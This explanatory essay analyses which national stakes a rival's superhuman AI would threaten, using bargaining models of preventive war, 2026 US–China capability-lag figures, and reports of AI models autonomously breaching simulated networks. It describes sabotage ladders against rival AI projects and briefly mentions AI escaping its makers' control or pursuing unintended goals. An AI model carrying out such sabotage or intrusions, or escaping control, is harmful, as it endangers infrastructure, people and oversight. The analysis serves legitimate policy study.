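# What a rival's superhuman AI would threaten: regime survival, hegemony or prosperity

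## The four things a rival's superhuman AI could threaten

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the competition as a matter of national security. Several of these companies want to build AI that would outperform people at nearly everything. If one country built such AI first, the other's leaders might find the result unacceptable and use force to stop it. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so force could lead to a war far worse than most of the losses it would prevent.

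It therefore matters what a leader would be risking war to protect. The debate covers four possible losses. The rival might use its AI to disarm the country's military, including its nuclear forces, bring down the government, or take the country's place as the leading power. The rival's economy might also leave the country's workers and companies behind. People tend to call all of these "losing the AI race", but a president or a party leader would have very different reasons to fight over each.

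### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or "superhuman AI", is AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI that can do AI research can help build its successor. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies running at once. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A runaway version of this loop is usually called an intelligence explosion.

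An AI lead is the gap between one country's most capable AI and its rival's. It has two parts, months of progress and computing power to run the AI. The lead in months is how long the follower will take to have an equally able model. Computing power determines how many copies each side can run, so a country with many more chips might get more done with a slightly older model.

A lead could in principle grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that no rival or coalition could stop its holder from getting its way. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two military possibilities. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most respects, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralize those weapons.

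A preventive war is started to avoid a worse position later, while a pre-emptive war is started because an attack seems imminent. Bombing a rival's data centres before its superintelligence exists would be preventive, since the feared harm is months or years away and may never happen. The argument for doing it anyway is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, which is known as a commitment problem.

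### The four stakes

A stake is what a leader expects to lose if the rival's AI succeeds and the rival uses it against the leader's country or government. The entries below are rough judgments, and several depend on how the rival behaves afterwards.

| Stake | Who loses | Can the loss be reversed? | How fast would it come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military disarmament | The state, and with it the ruler and the population | Probably not while the winner keeps its advantage | Hours or days, after a longer build-up |
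| Regime survival | The ruler and the ruling party | Rarely for the ruler; the country can recover | Days for a coup or a killing, years for slow erosion |
| Primacy | The state, and the officials, forces and firms that benefit from its position | In part, over decades | Years |
| Prosperity | Workers and companies first | Usually, though some industries never return | Weeks if a rival cuts off supplies, years if it wins markets |

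Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest case for fearing disarmament in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), which argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own, and argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could have the same effect. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, and a nuclear power with even a few surviving missiles could still retaliate. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors, tiny drones and missile defence to neutralise those missiles. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence.

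Losing the regime is different because the country survives. Germany and Japan recovered from their defeat in 1945, but their wartime rulers did not. AI could either protect a regime or threaten it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, stresses that authoritarian rulers have always depended on human enforcers, who have limits. Powerful AI could remove that dependence and make a government safer at home than any before it. But a foreign government with the same abilities might help to bring it down.

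Primacy, or hegemony, is the position of the strongest state, with the alliances, rules and privileges that go with it. Anthropic describes how the United States could begin to lose it by 2028 without any fighting. In this scenario, Chinese models are cheaper than American ones and only a few months behind. Chinese companies build data centres across lower-cost markets, and Beijing gains influence over the countries that use them. Chinese hackers also get deeper into American infrastructure, but that is a separate, military problem. American voters might notice very little of the loss of primacy for years.

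A rival's superhuman AI could also threaten prosperity. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if AI can do most work, capital turns into labour, and a country's economic weight comes to depend on how many AI chips it has. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could plausibly grow by tens of percent a year. But a neighbour's growth does not by itself make anyone poorer, and it may make many things cheaper. The term "economic threat" covers two different dangers. Commercial rivalry means losing markets, industries or income to a more productive competitor that has not cut off supply. Economic strangulation means that another state withholds goods the country cannot do without. A state does not need superintelligence to do this. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), China's hold on critical minerals already makes Washington reluctant to retaliate in trade disputes.

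Disarmament would expose a country to the other three threats as well, because a rival with a strategic monopoly could remove its government, rewrite the rules of trade and take what it wanted. A country that kept a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, could still deter an invasion even if it lost its leading position and half its industries.

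### How arguments slide from one stake to another

President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan leaves open what the winner gains and what the loser loses, and more careful speakers often do too.

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery collects statements of this kind from American executives, investors and politicians, and finds three separate fears in them: that China might overthrow the US government, that it might gain so much wealth and prestige that other countries copy its institutions instead of America's, and that it might fortify its own government so well that no outsider could overthrow it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, combines two of these fears when he warns that authoritarian states could use AI to "cement and expand their power". A government cements its power at home, but expanding it may mean either conquest or selling more data centres.

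If the Chinese government were safe from outside pressure, the United States would lose only the option of bringing it down. Beijing sees that option as a threat to regime survival, so it can hear a speech in Washington about the danger of permanent dictatorship in China as a statement of intent to overthrow the government.

Sliding between these losses also leads people to treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Good sales of Chinese models in poorer countries are evidence about commerce and perhaps about primacy, but not about whether China could find American submarines.

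### Could it, would it, and does the leader believe it?

The threat to each stake depends on whether the AI could cause the loss and whether the rival would choose to cause it, since a state that could disarm another might decline to. Leaders act on their beliefs about both, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Panickssery is reassuring about China's choices. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea. It spends 1.7% of its output on its military, against America's 3.4%. Panickssery goes too far in adding that China has never tried to overthrow a foreign government by covert means, since Mao's government armed communist insurgents in Burma. Panickssery also concedes a larger difficulty. A European in 1895 could have dismissed America's factories because its army was tiny, and would soon have been wrong. One reader replied that if China could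 take over the world with few resources and almost no risk, it obviously would. That seems more confident than any record could justify, but a state's restraint while it is weaker is limited evidence of how it would act once dominant.

How much the rival's intentions matter depends on what is at stake. Someone has to order a disarming strike, which is an attack meant to destroy or disable nuclear forces before their owner can use them. But a rival can displace a country's industries without any hostile decision, just by making better and cheaper products, and the country can lose its primacy the same way.

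Beliefs can change even when the facts do not, partly because the facts are hard to observe. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. They add that fear of a first strike might make states quick to use force in a crisis, even if the fear had no basis. Changing beliefs have already changed policy in Washington. JPMorganChase attributes the Biden administration's emphasis on denying China technology to an assumption that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China reached it first. The Trump administration no longer bases its policy on any single assumption of that sort, for reasons that include critical minerals and the revenues of American companies.

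### The proposal that made the question practical

What a leader would fight for became a practical question in 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues list escalating steps: spying on the developers, covertly spoiling training runs, launching open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, bombing them, and finally threatening things unrelated to AI. They consider bombing unlikely to be necessary, because sabotage is easy and data centres are hard to protect. They also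 think that states already face this threat of sabotage, whether or not governments have recognised it.

They start with survival, arguing that a rival's superintelligence endangers everyone if the rival loses control of it and lets the rival dominate everyone else if it keeps control. They therefore conclude that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". That conclusion follows much more easily if a government expects to lose its nuclear deterrent than if it expects to lose export markets. A threat to bomb American data centres is credible only if Beijing fears something worse than the American response, so the strength of MAIM depends on which of the four threats Chinese leaders think they face.

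### How large the lead is in late 2026

The United States is ahead of China by three to ten months on most measures. The most recent measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary ones. They serve as a rough comparison of the two countries because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best proprietary models are American.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a proprietary model had first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until the next release.

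Other measures give longer gaps:

- Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability.
- On hacking and other cyber skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open model, China's GLM-5.3, further back than that.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which model developers cannot see in advance.
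- David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, spoke in June 2026 of a lead of six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

The difference between public and private test results suggests that the smallest figures make the Chinese models look somewhat better than they are. None of these comparisons includes models that companies on either side have not released.

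The gap looks much wider in computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter export controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and uses these numbers to argue for tighter controls, aiming for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Huawei's output understates the computing power Chinese companies can use because, according to Anthropic's own paper, they also smuggle in American chips and rent others in Southeast Asia.

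The pace of progress may matter more than either gap. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after 11 weeks with access to internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results as showing that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

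At double the old pace, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead used to, so the gap in ability can grow even if the lead in months stays the same. Chinese companies may get a similar boost from their own models, and they also train on the outputs of American ones, which helps their models improve as the leader's do. METR's study covered only Anthropic, so it doesn't show how much of the acceleration Chinese companies share.

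A lead of three to ten months is much shorter than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner compared to the Gulf War. He thought a lead of months could also be decisive, but only in a rapid intelligence explosion, when those months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI substantially beyond it. Many people in 2024 considered such an explosion remote. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as implying superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and calls this the naive extrapolation.

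## Why a leader might fight over a future loss

A leader who expects a rival to become far stronger has reason to be afraid, but war wouldn't necessarily help. It would kill people in both countries and cost both of them money. If both governments can guess roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome now and avoid the fighting. Anyone who argues that fear of a rival's AI could lead to war has to explain why the two governments would fail to reach such an agreement.

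Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, sets out the puzzle with two players who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split or fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player ($50 minus the $20 cost), so each is better off with any split that gives both of them between $31 and $69. This is the bargaining model of war, and the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting is the bargaining range. The range exists because fighting destroys value, so a more destructive war makes it wider.

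Even when one player is much stronger, there are still deals that both prefer to fighting. If one player had a 90% chance of winning, fighting would be worth $70 to that player and minus $10 to the other. Any split that gave the stronger player more than $70 would leave both players better off than a war, so the weaker player would accept a bad deal rather than fight.

Fearon finds two main ways in which rational governments could still fail to reach a deal. One is that each government knows its own strength better than its rival does and has reasons to lie about it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed that Japan would not dare to attack, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan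 meant to win might have ruined the plan. Governments with secret AI models could face the same difficulty, because demonstrating a model might help a rival copy it or defend against it.

The other is the commitment problem. A deal can fail whenever one side will later have a reason to break it, whether or not that side is a rising state. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that fights over a prize nobody can divide, such as a throne, are also caused by this problem. Two states could draw lots for the throne, with the same odds that a war would give them, and both would be better off for not fighting. They don't draw lots because the loser might refuse to hand the throne over. Even if only one country could "win" superintelligence, the obstacle to a deal would still be that the winner could not make credible promises.

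### Why a fast shift in power defeats bargaining

Suppose one state is rising and the other is declining. The declining state can fight now, while its chances are still good, and secure a certain share of what is in dispute. To prevent this, the rising state has to offer at least as much in peace. It can give up a great deal now, but one year's concessions may not be enough, so it has to promise the rest for later years. Once it is strong, it will have no reason to keep those promises.

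The declining state stays strong enough to enforce most of the bargain if power shifts slowly. But if the shift is large and fast, everything the rising state can hand over now, plus everything it will still have reason to hand over later, may be worth less to the declining state than a war today. Powell shows that bargaining can then fail even if both sides have full information, agree about the odds, and would prefer a deal that someone could enforce.

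Fearon argues that a declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, nobody in Washington expected an invasion of the United States. Fearon reads the war that followed as an attempt to stop Iraq from gaining enough control over oil to dictate terms. Much of the American fear of losing primacy is likewise a fear of having to accept a rival's terms.

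The First World War is the standard example. German leaders in 1914 saw Russian military power growing and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, which could have broken up Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack, but nobody could have enforced such a promise, so making one would have done little good. Fearon doubts that this reasoning caused the war by itself, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the reasoning did make them much more willing to risk war.

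Some statistical evidence also supports this. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimates how strong states could expect their rivals to become, not only how strong those rivals already were. A state was more likely to start a war the better its rival's future chances of winning one looked.

### When a preventive war pays

A short calculation shows how large the shift has to be, and how cheap the war. Two states dispute something that yields 1 a year, such as the trade and influence that come with leadership of a region. A yield next year is worth only d times as much as a yield now. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, the war would cost it c, and the winner would keep the prize for good. War now is therefore worth

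p/(1−d) − c.

If the declining state keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is the entire yield, 1. By next year its chance of winning has fallen to p − x. The rising state will then offer just enough to make fighting unattractive, or nothing at all if fighting has become worthless. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + d × the larger of 0 and (p−x)/(1−d) − c.

Set d at 0.9, which makes permanent possession of the whole prize worth 10, and p at 0.5. War now is then worth 5 − c, and the results depend on x:

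| Fall in the chance of winning | War pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | No war pays |
| 7 percentage points | 1.3 |
| 10 percentage points or more | 4 |

With a shift of 5 points, peace is worth 5.05 − 0.9c, which is always more than the 5 − c from war. At 7 points, peace is worth 4.87 − 0.9c, so war is better if it costs less than 1.3. Fearon's own condition for preventive war, which with these numbers is c < 90x − 5, gives the same result. From 10 points on, the threshold stays at 4, because a war costing that much would already be worthless to the declining state next year and a larger shift would take nothing more away.

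If AI gave a country any serious military advantage, its rival's chance of winning a war could easily fall from 50% to 40%, so the damage from war would have to be what deterred the rival's leader. Damage of 4 is 40% of what the whole prize is worth. A more patient leader would accept more damage, but never more than half of the prize's value, because an even chance of winning is worth no more than that. A nuclear war could destroy the country's cities and most of its economy. No market or sphere of influence is worth twice that much, so a prize that the two sides could divide never justifies a nuclear war on its own.

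Powell measures the losses from war differently, as the share of the prize that the fighting destroys, and reaches a similar limit. If the states are patient and a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the declining state does better by fighting now once its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 11 percentage points. If the war would destroy a fifth, the drop has to exceed 25 points. If it would destroy half, no drop is large enough.

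A leader might still expect a war to do little damage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a state that thinks an American superintelligence would permanently undermine its security. That state might attack the data centres with cyber operations or conventional weapons, judging that the war could stay limited. The cost term in the formula would then be a small, certain loss plus some chance of an enormous one, and a leader who wanted to strike would be tempted to estimate that chance as low.

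### Adding the ruler's own survival

In the argument so far, the state is a single actor that cares only about the prize. Powell also considers a government with a rival faction at home. If victory would improve its chances of staying in power, the ruling faction may choose war even though a settlement would leave the country as a whole with more.

Let S be the value that a ruler puts on surviving, measured in the same units as the prize. The ruler loses S if the country loses the war, and loses it with probability q if the country declines in peace. Assume that the war costs at least 1 and that the shift is so large that resistance next year would be hopeless, with the chance of winning down to 10% or less. War now is then worth 5 − c − 0.5S to the ruler, and peace is worth 1 − 0.9qS. War pays if

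c < 4 + (0.9q − 0.5)S.

A ruler might value survival as highly as permanent possession of the whole prize, so that S is 10. If decline would bring the ruler down with a probability of 0.9, the threshold rises from 4 to 7.1. With a probability of 0.4, it falls to 2.6, and the ruler is more cautious than one who cared only about the prize. At about 0.56, the threshold stays at 4. Fear for survival therefore favours war only when decline seems more dangerous to the ruler than a war with an even chance of defeat. The fates of past leaders who lost wars or gave way are some guide to both risks.

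The more a ruler cares about survival, the stronger the effect in either direction. With S at 200 and q at 0.9, the ruler would accept a war that did 66 units of damage, over six times the value of the prize. With q at 0.4, the same ruler would refuse even a war that did no damage. Unlike the value of the prize, the value of survival has no upper limit, so in this model it could justify a nuclear war.

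But the formula assumes that the ruler survives every victory, an optimistic assumption for a nuclear war. If the war had a 90% chance of killing the ruler regardless of who won, 0.9 would replace 0.5 in the formula. Survival would then add nothing to the case for war, even if peace meant certain ruin.

A government that expects to lose export markets has little reason to set q anywhere near 0.56, while one that expects the rival's AI to disarm or overthrow it may set q close to 1.

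### Leaders rarely see the shift coming

The calculation assumes that the declining state knows how far its chances will fall. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead uses a model in which states must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. In this model, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than older models predict, because waiting is more attractive when the shift may never happen. In the example above, if the leader sees only a one-in-five chance of the large shift and otherwise expects the balance to stay the same, the most a war can cost and still be worthwhile falls from 4 to about 1.4.

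*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a rival of the United States may doubt that AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, that the Americans are about to get one, or that they would use it to threaten the rival's existence. Each of these doubts makes a preventive war less likely.

Uncertainty can also make war more likely. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make, rather than from economic growth. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to finish it in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. AI seems closer to the hidden case, since its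 abilities are hard for outsiders to measure.

Leaders also tend to be surer than they should be. Schub, in *Are You Certain*, argues that leaders and their advisers often exaggerate how precise their information is, especially when they have no combat experience or leave the people who run diplomacy out of the assessment. Friedman, in *War and Chance*, argues more generally that the most important judgments in international politics tend to be the most subjective. Estimating q is also a matter of judgment, since nobody can look it up. If S is 10, a ruler who puts q at 0.9 when it is really 0.5 will accept a war that costs up to 7.1, when the limit should be 3.5.

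### The rising state can slow down or share

A state that is about to become much stronger has a reason to limit its own rise, because its rival might otherwise attack first. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) models states that can bargain over the sources of their power as well as over the prize. In this model, shifts in power never lead to war, however large or fast they are. The rival does not need to trust the state that makes such a concession, because the concession itself leaves that state weaker.

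Governments do make such bargains. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis by negotiating over the missiles themselves, and in 1987 they agreed to give up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Such efforts don't always prevent war. France pulled its troops ten kilometres back from the German border on 30 July 1914, but the two countries were at war within days.

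Chadefaux concludes that when a shift in power leads to war, either the states could not bargain over power or they would have lost too much by doing so. Third parties, domestic politics and the difficulty of trading one source of power for another can all cause this. In Chadefaux's basic model, weapons are useful only for winning wars, but AI chips also run the civilian economy, so a country that gave up part of its computing power to reassure a rival would also give up income. Promising not to misuse its lead would require a much smaller sacrifice, but the rival would find the promise much harder to believe.

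*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The possibility of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the race even less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

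It is also unclear whether a war would solve the problem. In the calculation, the winner keeps the prize for good, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that such theories don't explain how fighting removes the commitment problem unless it destroys one of the states. A country that has lost its data centres can build new ones. If an attack only delays the rival by a year or two, the attacker suffers the losses of a war and then faces the same shift again, against an angrier opponent.

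### Leaders are not calculators

Governments contain people who disagree, and they do not always learn as the model predicts. If leaders were rational and each side had private knowledge of its own strength, a rival's refusal to back down should suggest that the rival is stronger than they thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had drawn that conclusion during a crisis. They often revised their view of the rival's willingness to fight, but not of their own chances of winning.

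Still, some leaders have reasoned much like the leaders in the model. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union but worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would lead to war or some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment they could choose. The Soviet arsenal grew for decades, but neither Eisenhower nor any later president started that war.

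## How an AI lead would become military strength

The case for a preventive war depends on how far a country expects its chance of winning to fall. A better AI model in a rival's laboratory lowers that chance only once the rival's armed forces turn it into attacks, plans or weapons, and some of these take far longer than others. A hacking unit can use a new model within days, but the F-35 fighter took 14 years from its main development contract in 2001 until the US Marines declared their first squadron ready for combat in 2015.

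### From a better model to a new weapon

A new weapon goes through roughly seven stages before it can affect a war. AI helps most with work that people do on computers.

| Stage | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Reading, coding, calculation, pursuing many ideas at once | Experiments with real materials |
| Design | Comparing thousands of designs in simulation | Measuring how real parts behave |
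| Testing | Choosing tests and analysing the results | Flying, firing and wearing out the real thing |
| Factories | Planning production lines, programming machines | Buildings, machine tools, metals, explosives, chips |
| Procurement | Drafting contracts, checking bids | Budgets, legislatures, quarrels between services |
| Training | Realistic simulators | Exercises by whole units with real equipment |
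| Doctrine (how forces plan to fight) | Running war games by the thousand | Persuading officers to give up methods they know |

Suppose a weapon takes 48 months to reach the troops: 12 for research and design, 15 for testing, 12 to set up production and 9 for training. An AI that made research and design ten times faster would cut the total only to about 37 months, because the other stages would still take 36. If better simulations also halved the testing time, the total would fall to about 30 months.

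Shortages can cancel out a lead in design. In 1944 Germany sent the Me 262 jet fighter into combat, where it was much faster than the Allies' propeller fighters. But Germany was short of heat-resistant metals for the engines, which often wore out within 25 hours, and the aircraft had little effect on the war. A superhuman engineer might have designed a better engine from the metals Germany did have, but Germany would still have needed factories to build it, and fuel and trained pilots to fly the aircraft.

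### Cyber operations

Cyber attacks skip most of these stages because software needs no factory. The best public evidence of how fast AI's ability to carry out such attacks is growing comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt an attack from start to finish. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

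AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the work took five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network followed many of the practices that security experts recommend, and the builders left no deliberate way in. In December AISI published the results for three OpenAI models:

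| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped during the attacks. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. At the newer model's median cost, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 such attacks.

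The test was easier than a real operation in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public versions will do. This caveat matters less for war than for crime, since a military would use a version without the safeguards. The lack of defenders matters more, because an army has staff who watch its network for intruders and remove them.

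Some targets are still too hard. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests in which the model looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rated as hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty category.

These results show how much a few months can matter. In about seven months, models went from succeeding in three of ten attempts on a weakly defended network to twelve of twelve on a hardened one. The best Chinese open-weight models trail by roughly that long on cyber skills. AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate from February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that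 rate, a country nine months ahead has models that can handle tasks nearly four times as long.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. The Linux project, which maintains software that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But repairs only help once someone installs them, and defenders have to keep their systems running in the meantime. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's David Chismon argues that attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders can. Even so, the NCSC has found that the AI-assisted attacks it has seen since September exploit old weaknesses.

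Breaking into a network is also far from enough to win a war. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that Russia had every reason to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine and never came close to disabling the country. Weisiger adds that even a very capable AI has no reliable way into a computer with no outside connection. The Stuxnet worm did get into Iran's isolated enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on a USB drive, but that operation took years to prepare and damaged one facility. An attacker who wanted to paralyse a whole military would have to get into many such systems, stay hidden in them, and trigger the attacks at about the same time.

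### Command, intelligence and planning

AI can also make existing forces more effective by sorting through satellite images and intercepted messages, proposing targets and writing plans. This should take less time than developing a new weapon, since the sensors and guns are already there. But a headquarters has to connect the model to its secret data, run it on secure computers and keep it working when the enemy jams communications. Commanders also have to trust it. Cutting planning time from a day to a minute makes little difference if the tanks need a week to arrive.

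Weisiger doubts that better planning would win wars easily, because a sensible opponent avoids being predictable. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses at random loses only a third of the rounds, however clever the other player is. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was a gamble, even though it looks like a triumph of planning. The Allies might have cut off the main attack if they had recognised it sooner. An AI might have found the same plan, but it could not have removed the risk. A newly deployed military AI may also have blind spots that an enemy can learn to exploit.

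The argument is weaker for intelligence than for planning. Choosing at random does not protect a player whose opponent can see the choice before moving. Weisiger accepts that one side would gain a great deal if AI let it find almost every tank and missile launcher as they moved. But the other side would respond with decoys, camouflage and attacks on the sensors.

### Mass-produced autonomous weapons

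Drones and other autonomous weapons depend most on factories, and China is strong in manufacturing. It produces close to 30% of the world's manufactured goods and most small commercial drones. Russia and Ukraine have both relied heavily on Chinese parts for their drones. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race, concedes in *Situational Awareness* that China is better at building things. In a decade, China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

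A drone also needs a small model that runs on a cheap onboard chip, so that it keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. A country with the best large models can use them to train better small ones, but this may give each of its drones only a modest advantage.

Having more weapons can matter more than having better ones. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of combat in which every weapon can aim at any enemy weapon. A side's strength is then the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. If China had three times as many drones as the United States, American drones would have to be nine times as effective to match them. The square probably exaggerates the effect of numbers in real battles, which are messier. But drones are easy to lose, so an army needs a constant supply of new ones. Weisiger expects the rate of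 resupply to limit even a military that uses AGI well.

Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would automate the factories too. Robots would build more robots, and the leader could then make billions of drones. That could eventually overturn China's manufacturing advantage. Suppose American output starts at a third of China's and doubles every year, while China's doubles every two years. The United States would catch up after a little over three years. But if Chinese factories got equally good AI nine months after the American ones, China's output would soon grow just as fast, and the United States might never catch up.

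### A four-year weapon and a nine-month lead

If China's AI trails America's by nine months and the United States starts work on an AI-designed weapon now, China would start nine months later. If both countries take four years to field the weapon, American forces would get it in month 48 and Chinese forces in month 57, so the United States alone would have it for nine months.

The Americans would not have many of the new weapons during their nine-month lead. If each country needs three years to re-equip its forces at a steady pace, the Americans have replaced a quarter of their equipment when the first Chinese units arrive. Their advantage never exceeds that quarter, and it disappears in month 93. If re-equipping takes only one year, the same lead gives three quarters of American forces the weapon before China has any. Fast production makes a given AI lead much more valuable.

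The result also changes if one country fields weapons faster. If China needs three years instead of four, it gets the weapon in month 45, three months before the United States, despite its worse AI. Espionage can also offset an AI disadvantage. If China steals the finished design in month 12 and then needs the same 36 months for testing, production and training, both countries get the weapon at the same time.

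The AI lead might also grow. If Chinese AI improves at half the American pace, China falls another 12 months behind for every year of American progress. The table shows how long the United States would be the only one of the two countries with a weapon that it puts into service four years from now, assuming that its current AI lead is nine months and that both countries field weapons equally fast.

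| Time to field the weapon | Lead stays the same | Lead grows by 6 months a year | Lead grows by 12 months a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 2 years | 9 months | 21 months | 33 months |
| 6 months | 9 months | 30 months | 51 months |

The top row does not change because work on those weapons has to start now, with today's lead. By the time those weapons reach the troops, the laboratory lead could have grown to 57 months, but new weapons would not fully reflect it for another four years. Cyber tools take days or weeks to deploy, so they would reflect almost the whole laboratory lead.

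### Could the lead be decisive?

Aschenbrenner's forecast implies that superintelligence would speed up military progress at least tenfold. At ten times the usual pace, a nine-month lead would equal seven and a half years of ordinary progress. The coalition had a 20- to 30-year lead over Iraq in 1991. For a nine-month lead to match even the low end of that range, military technology would have to advance about 27 times as fast as usual, and the new weapons would have to reach the troops just as quickly.

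Hendrycks and colleagues also think a lead could be decisive, because superintelligence would speed up every later military innovation. The leading country could then pull ahead in many areas at once, so its rival could not catch up by copying a single weapon.

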